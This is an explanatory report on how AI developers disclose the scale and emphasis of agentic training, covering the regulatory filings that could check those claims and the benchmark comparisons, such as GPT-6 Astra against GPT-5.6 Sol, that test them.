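The table compares what developers disclosed about agentic training in seven releases. The figures for Kimi K3 come from the newsletter summary, and a second summary, *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, gives the same totals. A sandbox is a sealed-off virtual computer, and an image is the saved set of files and programs that a sandbox starts from.

Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, a version of K3 with further post-training, in October 2026 and announced it on Kimi's website. The other new entry, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), reports that DeepSeek used standard training algorithms and put almost all its effort into data and environments.

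| Model | Environments, tools and tasks | Domains | Missing from the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 | Over 10,000 environments, each with one task and at least 20 tools | More than 20 | Environments per domain, attempts per task |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | No counts | Three specialists, one for agentic coding and tool use | Number of environments, split of effort between specialists |
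| Kimi K3 | 51,219,741 sandboxes from 1,505,678 images | Three, at three levels of effort | How many sandboxes were for training and how many for tests |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | No counts | "Hundreds" | Every amount |
| DeepSeek-V4 | No counts | Specialists in at least four areas | Number of environments, split of effort between specialists |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | No counts | No list | Number of environments, amount of each kind of data |
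| KAT-Coder-V2 | Tens of thousands of sandboxes running at once | Five | Number of distinct tasks |

For the Microsoft, DeepSeek and KwaiKAT models, the last column refers to the developer's overview of its training, and the numbers may appear later in the report. Microsoft AI's report, for example, has about five pages on agentic training and an appendix on building software environments.

Moonshot disclosed far more about K3 than about K3.1 Pro. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the later announcement as "a launch post rather than a technical report". Moonshot's post credits the gains to "substantially larger post-training compute" but gives no figure. This process claim is as vague as OpenAI's about Astra, even though Moonshot had published exact counts three months earlier. It is therefore better to judge openness separately for each release.

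### Why counts of environments are weak evidence

Kimi K3's figure in the table is thousands of times larger than LongCat's, but the two figures can't be used to compare how much agentic training the models had, because the developers counted different things. Moonshot counted every virtual computer it started, an average of 34 per image, including those it used for testing. Meituan counted distinct environments, each of which could have been used for any number of attempts.

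The numbers in Meituan's report also vary. It gives "over 10,000" environments in one place, "tens of thousands" in another, and up to 32,000 running at once. These figures are compatible if several copies of an environment ran at the same time, but someone quoting the report could choose whichever one suited their argument.

"Domain" is no better defined. Moonshot trained K3 in three domains and K3.1 Pro in hundreds. The company probably counted "coding" as one domain the first time and as dozens the second, since it's unlikely to have expanded its training a hundredfold in three months.

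Even environments of the same kind differ in size and difficulty. One may take a model ten steps and another several hundred. A count also doesn't show how often the developer used each environment, which can matter more than how many it built. An invented example makes the point:

- Developer A builds 20,000 environments. Its model makes 8 attempts in each, and an attempt averages 5,000 tokens. That is 160,000 attempts and 0.8 billion tokens of agentic training.
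- Developer B builds 2,000 environments. Its model makes 320 attempts in each, and an attempt averages 40,000 tokens. That is 640,000 attempts and 25.6 billion tokens.

B has a tenth as many environments as A but 32 times as much agentic training. A's training may still have emphasized agentic work more, if emphasis means the share of reinforcement learning devoted to it. For example, if A used 1 billion tokens in all its reinforcement learning and B used 100 billion, agentic tasks made up 80% of A's tokens and about 26% of B's. A full disclosure needs both the amount and the share, because neither can be calculated from the number of environments.

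A large number of tasks is still a sign that the developer wanted agentic skill, but a weaker one than when environments were expensive. At the prices that Barber and Denain heard, no company would buy 10,000 tasks unless it wanted that skill. Software like Meituan's can presumably produce another thousand for much less.

More material doesn't always produce a better model, either, so a larger advertised figure doesn't necessarily mean better training. Meituan selected 210,000 examples of general reasoning from a much larger collection, favouring varied examples that exposed gaps in the model's ability. Models trained on the selection did better on several reasoning tests than models trained on the whole collection.

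### The share of computing

The best single measure of emphasis on agentic training would be the share of all training computation used for agentic reinforcement learning. None of the descriptions in the table gives that share, or even the share for reinforcement learning as a whole.

Outsiders can sometimes estimate part of the computation used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Microsoft AI trained MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens in pretraining and 3.55 trillion in the next stage. About 35 billion of the model's parameters are active for any one token, so these two stages took roughly 7 × 10²⁴ operations.

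Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token because the model first has to write the attempt, which adds about two operations per parameter. For reinforcement learning to make up a tenth of the total compute, MAI-Thinking-1 would have had to write and learn from about 2.8 trillion tokens. This estimate is crude because it ignores the text the model reads from its tools and the extra compute that very long attempts need. For a better estimate, a reader would need the developer to report the number of tokens in all the attempts, split by type of task.

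The developer should also say whether it counts operations or hours of processor time. Processors are often partly idle during agentic training, waiting for slow tools or a few very long attempts. Meituan reports that, while the model was making attempts, its processors handled about 63% of the requests they had room for. Reinforcement learning can therefore account for a much larger share of the hours than of the operations, and a company could truthfully publish whichever figure it preferred.

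### What ablations add

Counts and shares describe what a developer put into training. To find out whether one part of the training made a difference, the developer can run an ablation, which means training the model again without that part and comparing the results.

Real users give unclear instructions, and real tools crash or return incomplete results, so Meituan added such faults to its training environments, starting with mild ones. It compared the resulting model with one trained without faults and with the model as it was before this reinforcement learning. It tested all three on VitaBench and τ²-Bench, which measure tool use, and on a version of each with added faults, and averaged the scores over four attempts.

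| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Trained without faults | Trained with faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench | 10.0 | 28.6 | 29.3 |
| VitaBench with faults | 6.3 | 13.3 | 20.5 |
| τ²-Bench | 78.8 | 87.1 | 88.2 |
| τ²-Bench with faults | 58.8 | 62.2 | 67.1 |

Training with faults added 7.2 and 4.9 points on the faulty versions of the tests, but changed scores on the ordinary versions by only 0.7 and 1.1 points. This comparison is much better evidence than a statement that Meituan "trained for robustness", because it links a particular kind of training to a particular gain. Most of the improvement on ordinary VitaBench (first column) came from reinforcement learning without faults, which raised the score from 10.0 to 28.6.

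Meituan gives no margins of error for these scores, so the differences of about one point may be due to chance. Meituan probably also designed the faults in the tests, and if they resemble the ones in training, the gain with unfamiliar faults could be smaller. The model trained with faults still lost 21 points on τ²-Bench when faults appeared.

An ablation can also show that a gain didn't come from training. Meituan reports a headline score of 73.1% on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches. The model reached it with a system that summarizes its notes when they pass 80,000 tokens and, if the search runs long, discards them and starts again. The same model and system scored 55.8% with the smallest allowance of computing, so about 17 points of the headline score came from letting the model work longer.

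Without an ablation, claims about what caused an improvement are less well supported. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* attributes "essentially all of the observed gains" to better synthetic data and environments because DeepSeek didn't change the training algorithms. This reasoning is sensible, and DeepSeek is in a good position to know. But the argument doesn't separate the effect of the data from that of the environments, or the effect of agentic tasks from that of other tasks. To learn whether the agentic environments mattered, DeepSeek would have to train a version without them.

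Frontier developers rarely publish ablations of their largest models, mainly because of the cost. They can run ablations on small models, but a change that helps a small model may help a large one less. Microsoft AI notes that the apparent benefit of a new dataset often shrinks as compute increases, so it tests changes on a series of increasingly large models before adopting them.

### What outsiders can rerun

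Outsiders can repeat the developer's tests if they have the model's weights (its trained parameters). Maier pointed out in October that nobody outside Moonshot could yet check the scores for K3.1 Pro. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that in November the company put the weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

Outsiders can now try to reproduce the 65.7% that Moonshot reports on Terminal-Bench 4.0, provided they use the same harness and settings. They can't reproduce its 61.2% on Kimi Code Bench, because that test is internal to the company. Running the models also takes a lot of hardware, since K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each, and K3.1 Pro is similar in size.

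The two Kimi releases also allow an unusually clean comparison, because K3.1 Pro is K3 with more post-training and both sets of weights are public. Anyone with the hardware can test both models to see what the extra training achieved as a whole. They can't tell which part of the training was responsible, because Moonshot trained on hundreds of domains together and deliberately weakened the model's hacking skills in the same release.

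To repeat Meituan's experiment on training with faults, outsiders would need both the finished model and the version trained without faults. A developer has already paid to train such intermediate versions, so releasing them would cost it little and would let others check its ablations.

Published code usually covers less than people assume. *Kimi K3*, Diogenes's inventory of what Moonshot released with that model, lists six code repositories under permissive licences and the weights under a more restrictive one. One of the six is AgentENV, the system that ran K3's sandboxes. An engineer can use it to start, pause and copy virtual computers as Moonshot did, and to test Moonshot's claim that a paused one resumes in 49 milliseconds. But *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* found no reinforcement learning code in the repository, so the engineer can't use it to repeat the training.

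Published environments are more useful for checking what a developer says it emphasized in training. An outsider can count them, read the tasks, look for faulty scoring and measure how often various models succeed. The *INTELLECT 3 Technical Report* is a partial example. It gives results for its model and rival models in public environments that anyone can run, but those environments were used for evaluation. A developer that published its training environments would still have to publish its logs to show how often it had used each one.

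## Comparing the release with records the law requires

Developers choose what to include in a launch page or a technical report. In some other documents, they must answer questions set by law and can be punished for a false answer. A reader can check a claim in the release by comparing it with the developer's answer to a legally required question on the same subject. If the developer repeats the claim there, it has more to lose by being wrong. If the answer differs, either one of the documents is wrong or they use words in different senses. Often no required question covers the subject, and then the developer's silence is not evidence either way.

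The table shows the main sources of such documents in December 2026. For the two California laws, it follows the text as enacted.

| Law | What the developer must disclose | Who sees it | In force since | Penalty for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, public summary | Sources and rough size of the training data | Everyone | 2 August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
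| EU AI Act, Annex XI | Intended tasks, training methods, design choices, data, computing | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | The same dates | The same |
| California SB 53 | Intended uses of a new frontier model; from large developers, also risk assessments and a safety framework | Mostly everyone | 1 January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation, for certain statements about safety |
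| California AB 2013 | The training datasets and how they serve the system's purpose | Everyone | 1 January 2026 | None of its own |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Nothing routinely, but the agency can demand documents | The agency | 1938, for deceptive practices | Usually an order first, then fines for breaking it |
| US securities law | Business, finances and material risks, when selling shares to the public | Everyone | 1933 | Damages to investors; prison for wilful falsehood |

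### The European summaries, line by line

Every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU must publish a summary of the model's training content, using a form from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. For models released before August 2025, companies generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to a law firm's briefing, WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) says developers should complete the form accurately and in good faith, and that it covers data from every stage of training. A developer therefore can't leave out post-training data by arguing that only pretraining counts.

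The next table sets Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) beside the one that OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra.

| Part of the form | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model it is based on | "Not applicable" | None |
| Amount of data | Over 10 trillion tokens of text and 1 billion images | The same, plus over 1 million hours each of audio and video |
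| Kinds of text | Prose, code, maths, synthetic text, and prompts and preference data from reinforcement learning | Web pages, reference works, technical documents, code, synthetic and human-written text |
| Latest data | July 2026 | 6 August 2026 |
| Public datasets | Common Crawl (a large archive of web pages), datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face, maths, captioned images | Common Crawl, scientific and technical material, code, captioned images, speech |
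| Licensed data | Yes | Neither yes nor no, with a note about "broad partnerships" |
| Other private data | "Diverse domains and content types" | "A diverse set of domains and contexts" |
| Data from its own web crawler | Technical documentation, open-source software, reference, document-sharing and maths sites | Academic, patent, legal, government, document-sharing and community sites |
| User data | Chats and coding sessions, where users allow it, and employees' use of internal models | ChatGPT and Codex, but not conversations with Astra itself |
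| Synthetic data | From language, vision and speech models, some of them unreleased | From GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6 and specialized models, for purposes such as reasoning and coding |
| Other sources | Physical texts | Data made by OpenAI and its vendors, including examples of knowledge work |
| Processing | Copyright opt-outs and removal of illegal content | The same |

Neither company mentions tool use, training environments or agentic tasks. In OpenAI's summary, "agent" appears only in "user-agent", the label that identifies its web crawler.

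The best hint in the Opus 5 summary is the line about coding sessions. People who use Anthropic's coding tools often have the model edit files and run programs, so records of those sessions would probably include agentic work. But Anthropic writes only that such data "may be used", which describes what its policies permit. The summary also mentions prompts from reinforcement learning, which confirms that Anthropic used the method, but it doesn't give the subject of any prompt.

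Anthropic voluntarily disclosed more about agentic training in its system card, which includes training extracts that are missing from the legally required document.

OpenAI's summary is more useful because it can be compared with a specific claim on the launch page, "targeted training for professional environments". In the summary, OpenAI says it created knowledge-work data with professionals to improve how its models help with such work. This is a second claim about how OpenAI trained its models for professional work, and a false statement in the summary could lead to a fine. It is good evidence that OpenAI deliberately chose training material for that purpose.

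It doesn't show that this training was agentic. The professionals could have built environments in which Astra had to complete a spreadsheet, or written model answers for it to imitate. OpenAI also doesn't say how much of this training there was. The word "targeted" also appears in the summary, where it describes synthetic data. OpenAI lists coding among the purposes of that data, but not office work or computer use.

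OpenAI gives its crawling period as "approximately March 2013" to May 2026, although the company was founded in December 2015. The first date may be a misprint, or OpenAI may have counted older material that someone else collected. Some of the training data arrived as late as August, after that period ended, so at least the latest data came from something other than OpenAI's own crawling. It could have come from users, vendors or other AI models.

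A summary can also become outdated as the model changes. OpenAI writes that its disclosures apply to GPT-6 Astra and "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". If that includes GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, there may be no separate account of what OpenAI added. When a developer trains a model further on data that changes the summary, the European Commission asks for updates every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. A minor change since September could therefore stay out of the summary until March 2027.

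### Why a list of sources hides the emphasis

Developers use the form to report where their data came from, but the parts of an agentic task come from several places. In the environment for fixing a faulty login check, for example, the website's code belongs under public datasets if it came from a public collection. A vendor's instructions for the task could go under private data or other sources, and a reference solution written by another AI model counts as synthetic data. Dividing the environment this way makes the developer's entries look much like those of a company that used the same code only for pretraining.

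The form has no obvious place for the most important part, reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts. The section on synthetic data is about training on the outputs of "another AI model". A strict reader of the European Commission's notice could put the attempts under "other sources", since the form is meant to cover all the data, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentions them there. The program that scores the attempts isn't training content in the ordinary sense, and the form has no question about how much computing the developer used for them.

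The size ranges don't help either, because the highest of the three for text has no upper limit. The 33.55 trillion tokens that Microsoft AI used in the first two stages of training MAI-Thinking-1 would fall in that range with or without another 2.8 trillion tokens of agentic attempts. Developers may also exclude "dynamic datasets" from the size estimate, a term the form doesn't define. A company could argue that it covers data the model produces during training.

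The Commission designed the form mainly to help copyright holders, and people whose personal data had been used, enforce their rights. It also expected some benefit for researchers and competition. Its notice expressly protects "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models". The form's section on illegal content also does not cover selecting data to make a model more capable.

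Protecting that detail is reasonable, but the form could let developers tick a range for the tokens they used in training on coding, computer use and office work, as it does for text and images, without exposing it. Anthropic and OpenAI could have added this information in the form's optional comment boxes without any change in the law.

### Independent gradings

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin grades these summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the method, which has 242 measures covering the whole document and each part of the form. The transparency score combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and the usefulness score combines accessibility and ease of comprehension. The researchers first applied the method to five summaries they had found by 12 January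 2026, when no major developer had published one.

In August, the AI Accountability Lab gave the Opus 5 summary 56.45% for transparency, a C, and 48.92% for usefulness, a D+. The lab's entry, *Claude Opus 5* (2026), criticizes Anthropic for describing its data only in general terms, naming only one dataset, Common Crawl, and not listing the services that supplied user data or the models that generated synthetic data. The lab invites developers to report updates, but the entry includes no reply from Anthropic.

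These grades are weak evidence of how well Anthropic disclosed its training emphasis. Only 28 of the 242 measures concern synthetic data and other sources, where a developer would be most likely to describe agentic tasks, so a full account of agentic training might raise the total only slightly. Some individual scores are also odd. The part on private datasets got 100% for usefulness even though Anthropic named no datasets, because the lab scored only comprehension there and found the short answer easy to understand.

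The lab's "correctness" score grades Anthropic's disclosure, but readers could mistakenly think the lab had checked the company's answers against its training. The lab defines correctness as information that is "accurate, validated, and reliable", and gave Opus 5 a score of 83.67% overall and 100% for private datasets. Nobody outside Anthropic could compare those unnamed datasets with the company's description of them, so a high score doesn't establish that the disclosure is true.

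The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run mainly by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, covers a wider range of documents. It scores each company out of 100, with one point for each item on which the company discloses enough about its main model or practices. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest.

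Several companies' scores did fall, OpenAI's by 14 points and Anthropic's by 5, but the two averages aren't directly comparable. In 2025 the researchers changed the criteria, making several of them stricter, and added four companies. DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney scored 32, 26, 14 and 14 (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact average for all 13 companies as 40.69. Without the four new companies, it would have been about 49, so about half of the apparent fall comes from grading different companies.

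Two of the index's topics, the mix of subjects in the training data and how a company allocates its computing, come close to covering training emphasis. Wan and colleagues found that training data and training computing were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The results are also old by industry standards. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) reports grades for Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, not Opus 5 or Astra.

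Developers can submit a report to the index and clarify their practices during scoring. OpenAI submitted a report in 2025, while the researchers had to prepare Anthropic's themselves. Wan and colleagues found that companies that took part more fully scored considerably higher, which makes comparisons between companies less fair. Like the Dublin lab, the index grades disclosure without testing whether it is true, so a company could gain points for a detailed but false description of its training environments.

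### What the AI Office can ask for

European officials can demand better information than the public gets. The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* lists what a developer must document, including the tasks the model is intended to perform, the training methods, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". The law firm Taylor Wessing's guide, *Obligations on GPAI providers*, notes that the developer must give this documentation to the AI Office or national authorities on request.

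An engineer could answer the phrase about optimisation literally, without revealing what the training emphasised. A language model is optimised first to predict text and then to earn reward, whether the rewards come from hotel bookings or poetry. Other items in the annex are harder to sidestep. The developer must explain its key design choices and the reasons for them, describe how it selected its data, and state how much computing it used. A decision to spend heavily on agentic environments would surely count as a key design choice, but the annex doesn't expressly require the developer to break down the computing by skill.

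False statements in these records are risky for developers because the AI Office can request documents, have independent experts evaluate the model and, in serious cases, require its withdrawal from the market. Article 101 of the Act sets a maximum fine of 3% of turnover for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to information requests, although *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum for failing to comply with such requests, at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. Developers can be fined for both negligent and intentional breaches.

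The office has started using these powers. It made its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies, which the Commission didn't name, and mostly concerned safety and copyright. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* stresses that these are requests for information, not findings against anyone. Three months later, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

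The office probably would not catch a false statement about training emphasis on its own. The European Commission says it can check whether the public summary has been filled in correctly, but it won't check the training data work by work. Christoph says the office is badly short of staff and that companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice can expect fewer requests. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed. According to an open letter summarized by Uuk, the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and the EU should build the capacity to verify them.

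An employee is more likely to know that a statement is false, and Mätzler reports that the office has opened a channel for whistleblowers. The public will probably never see what a developer tells the regulator under Annex XI, so the requirement helps outsiders only indirectly. A developer that exaggerates its agentic training in an advertisement has to decide whether to repeat the exaggeration to a regulator that can demand the records.

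### The two California laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *Silent Revision* (2026), a paper on unannounced changes to safety frameworks. The act applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report that includes the model's intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and publish the framework they use to manage it.

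Developers must state a model's "intended uses", which means saying what the model is for, but not how it was trained. The law bans false statements only about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their own frameworks. It also exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. The ban would almost certainly not cover a false claim about training on spreadsheets, but it might cover a false denial of training for hacking or biological weapons, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes both.

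California's AB 2013, passed in 2024, requires more useful information. A developer that offers a generative AI system to Californians must post a high-level summary of its training datasets, including how they further the system's intended purpose and why any of the data was cleaned or modified. A company that bought thousands of office tasks to improve an office assistant should find it hard to write a proper summary without mentioning them.

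AB 2013 requires only a high-level summary and sets no penalty of its own, so a vague answer may still comply. California could probably enforce it under its general unfair competition law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A reader should still compare the developer's AB 2013 statement with the EU summary, particularly where one gives a reason for using some data and the other lists only the source.

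### Advertising and securities law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. It doesn't require developers to describe their training, but those that do can't mislead customers about something that matters to them. The agency also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them. It could check a factual claim such as "trained on 20,000 accounting tasks" against the developer's records, but "the world's best computer use model" may be too close to ordinary boasting to be worth pursuing.

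In 2025, the FTC challenged a training claim by Workado, which sold software for detecting AI-written text. According to the complaint, Workado advertised that it had developed the product with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned to work well only on academic writing. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, but the complaint cited a test in which accuracy on general text was 53%. The company settled, agreeing to make no more claims about effectiveness without reliable evidence. It paid no fine, because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement of this kind. Each violation of the settlement order can bring a fine of more than $50,000.

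In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency had sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, which are separate from training emphasis. The FTC could ask for training records if it suspected a deceptive claim about training, and lying to federal investigators is a crime. But the companies' replies are normally confidential, so a subpoena alone is not evidence for or against what they have said about their models.

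A company that wants to sell shares to the public in the United States files a public registration statement, usually on Form S-1. If the statement contains a material falsehood when it takes effect, investors can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. Companies often revise these statements before the sale, so readers should use the latest amendment.

In its amended S-1 of November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It explained that it had relied more on expectations about future models than on observations of current ones, so an investor can tell which part is a forecast. However, the disclosure is about the speed of research, not the skills that Anthropic trained for.

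The form requires audited accounts and a description of the business, but no breakdown of training by skill. The press report cited by Barber and Denain said Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion a year on training environments. If it spent that much, the accounts would have to include the cost, but they could include it in a much larger total for research and development, without showing whether the environments were for coding, computer use or office work.

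## Testing the claimed skill independently

Outsiders can't inspect OpenAI's training records, but they can test GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI gave Astra "targeted training for professional environments" and the training worked, Astra should do office work better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. To test this, outsiders need a definite prediction, tasks that OpenAI didn't choose, the same conditions for both models and a margin of error.

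### Turning the claim into a prediction

"Better at tool use" could mean picking the right tool more often, finishing longer jobs or making fewer serious mistakes. An outsider has to choose one meaning before running a test. For example, they could predict that Astra will complete more AutomationBench tasks than Sol, by more than the margin of error, when both run at maximum effort in the same harness. AutomationBench, made by the software company Zapier, puts an agent in a simulated company with 47 apps, gives it a single instruction and checks whether the right records changed.

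It's best to write the prediction down before testing, because the choice of tests can determine the result. OpenAI listed Astra at 61.2 and Sol at 60.9 on the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's combined benchmark score. The firm then rebuilt the index with harder tasks and more private test sets, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra 6 points ahead of Sol. Both results may be correct, but someone choosing between them afterwards could report either no progress or a clear improvement.

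The tester has to use the same harness for both models and describe it. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, complains that developers publish agentic coding scores with very little information about the harness, prompts or tools.

Giving two models the same budget can mean giving them the same effort setting, the same number of tokens or the same amount of money, and each is a different test. When Artificial Analysis ran Astra and Sol at maximum effort on its coding tests, Astra used a third as many tokens per task as Sol but cost about 15% more. A tester can defend any of the three choices but has to say which one it made.

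The tester should also rerun the older model instead of copying its published score. When the makers of the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0 changed its task files in August, Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5 again and withdrew the figures it had published a month earlier.

### How Astra compared with its predecessor

Artificial Analysis ran both OpenAI models on several tests. The margins in the table are rough estimates, not the firm's own.

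| Test | Tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Difference in points | Rough 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench-AA (business workflows) | 657 | 60% | 69% | +9 | ±5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work in a terminal) | 66 | 40% | 59% | +19 | ±17 |
| GDP.pdf (questions about professional documents) | 100 | 27% | 31% | +4 | ±13 |
| DeepSWE (long programming tasks) | 113 | 72% | 68% | −4 | ±12 |

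Each margin is

1.96 × √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and n is the number of tasks. The first three task counts come from Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, its current description of its methods, and the fourth assumes that it used all of DeepSWE. The formula ignores repeated attempts and the fact that both models faced the same tasks, so the true margins are probably narrower.

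The prediction about AutomationBench holds. The gain in terminal work also looks real, because Artificial Analysis found the same 19-point difference when it ran both models in Codex, and OpenAI reported a difference of about 21 points. The other two results are too close to show which model is better. On DeepSWE, OpenAI scored Astra slightly higher than Sol and Artificial Analysis scored it slightly lower, which is unsurprising given a 12-point margin of error.

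The size of the AutomationBench gain is less certain than its direction. OpenAI listed 41.4% for Astra and 18.1% for Sol, which is more than double, but when Artificial Analysis ran its own implementation of the test, Astra's score was about a seventh higher than Sol's. A customer can't tell from these numbers which gain is closer to what they would see at work.

Some results count against OpenAI's claim. Artificial Analysis compares models' work in pairs on GDPval-AA v2, a set of tasks from 44 occupations, and turns the results into Elo ratings, as in chess. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated d points above another should win a comparison with probability

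1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Astra scored about 45 points below Sol on this test, which means a judge would prefer Sol's work about 56% of the time. Artificial Analysis adapted the test from OpenAI's own dataset, so it is hard to dismiss as unfair to OpenAI. The firm found that Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may be stopping too soon.

On AA-Briefcase, which simulates projects lasting several weeks, Astra gained about 90 points, equivalent to winning 63% of comparisons. But its rating for presentation quality fell, and Sol still had the highest. On its launch page, OpenAI calls Astra its best model for making well laid out slides. The presentation rating covers more than slides and is judged by AI models, so the lower rating weakens OpenAI's claim but doesn't refute it.

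An outsider could fairly report that Astra is better than Sol at business workflows and terminal work, but "better at professional work" would be too broad a claim.

### What the main testers measure

Artificial Analysis now builds its index from nine tests, giving a quarter of the weight each to knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. Five use private questions, which are harder for developers to train on. The firm sometimes gets access to a model before its release. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, dated the day of the release, included several scores from Artificial Analysis.

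The ARC Prize Foundation is a nonprofit that makes puzzles meant to be easy for people and unfamiliar to AI. Four leading developers reported scores on its tests in their 2025 model cards, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The foundation tests commercial models on "semi-private" tasks, which it doesn't publish but has to send to the developer's servers. It requires developers to agree not to keep the data, though it admits that some may leak over time. It discloses that AI companies are among its donors and says that donors get no special access to its tests and no say over when it publishes.

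Epoch AI made FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, and runs models on it. It also collects other people's results. For OSWorld 2.0, it takes the scores from the public leaderboard, so its chart isn't a second measurement.

METR, a nonprofit, is best known for estimating the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Developers also give METR access to models for safety testing. Anthropic reports that METR's tests of its September model supported the company's view that the model posed a low risk in automating AI research. Those results are useful evidence about that risk, but little evidence of whether the model got better at spreadsheets.

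### When the developer runs someone else's test

A score on a well-known benchmark can look independent even when the developer ran the test. Anthropic says it ran most of the tests in the Fable 5.1 card itself. It used its own harness for Toolathlon, a test of 108 tool-use tasks in 32 applications, and its scores for two older models were about three points higher than those on the public leaderboard. Anthropic traced the difference to runs in which the original harness produced nothing, which the leaderboard counts as failures.

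A developer's own tests don't always favor its newer model. On Toolathlon, Fable 5.1 scored 77.8% and the older Opus 5 scored 80.6%, so the newer model was no better at tool use by this measure. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 with safety filters on and the older models with them off. The filters ended four of the 324 attempts, but Fable 5.1 would have reached only 79.0% even if all four had succeeded. With 108 tasks, the remaining gap could easily be due to chance.

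The details of a harness can greatly affect scores on OfficeQA Pro, a set of questions about old US Treasury documents. Anthropic gave its models the documents as extracted text, and Claude Mythos 5 scored 67.1%. Databricks, which made the test, gave Claude Fable 5 the documents as images, and it scored 57.9%. Both have the same underlying model, so the form of the documents probably explains most of the nine-point difference.

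Safeguards can also interfere with an outsider's tests. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's apps passed flagged prompts to the weaker Opus 4.8. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, testers had to search the logs to find out which model had answered. The company also kept prompts for 30 days, which conflicts with ARC Prize's normal conditions. To address the switch between models, Artificial Analysis labels its Fable 5.1 results "with fallback", so readers at least know that the results are for the product and not the model alone.

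### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and the score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed. A score of 62.7% therefore doesn't mean a model solved 62.7% of the games.

OpenAI announced that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* confirms that score from the foundation's own runs on semi-private games, but also reports a score of 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness. The "Provider Adapter" in the table is a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing a model's memory.

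| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, standard harness | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

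ARC Prize runs each test once, so small differences in the table may be chance. This could be part of the reason why Astra did worse at low effort than with none in the standard harness. But the adapter beat the standard harness by at least 35 points at every setting, which chance can't explain. (ARC Prize's policy caps the cost of a run at $10,000. All 12 of these runs cost more, so the policy may be out of date.)

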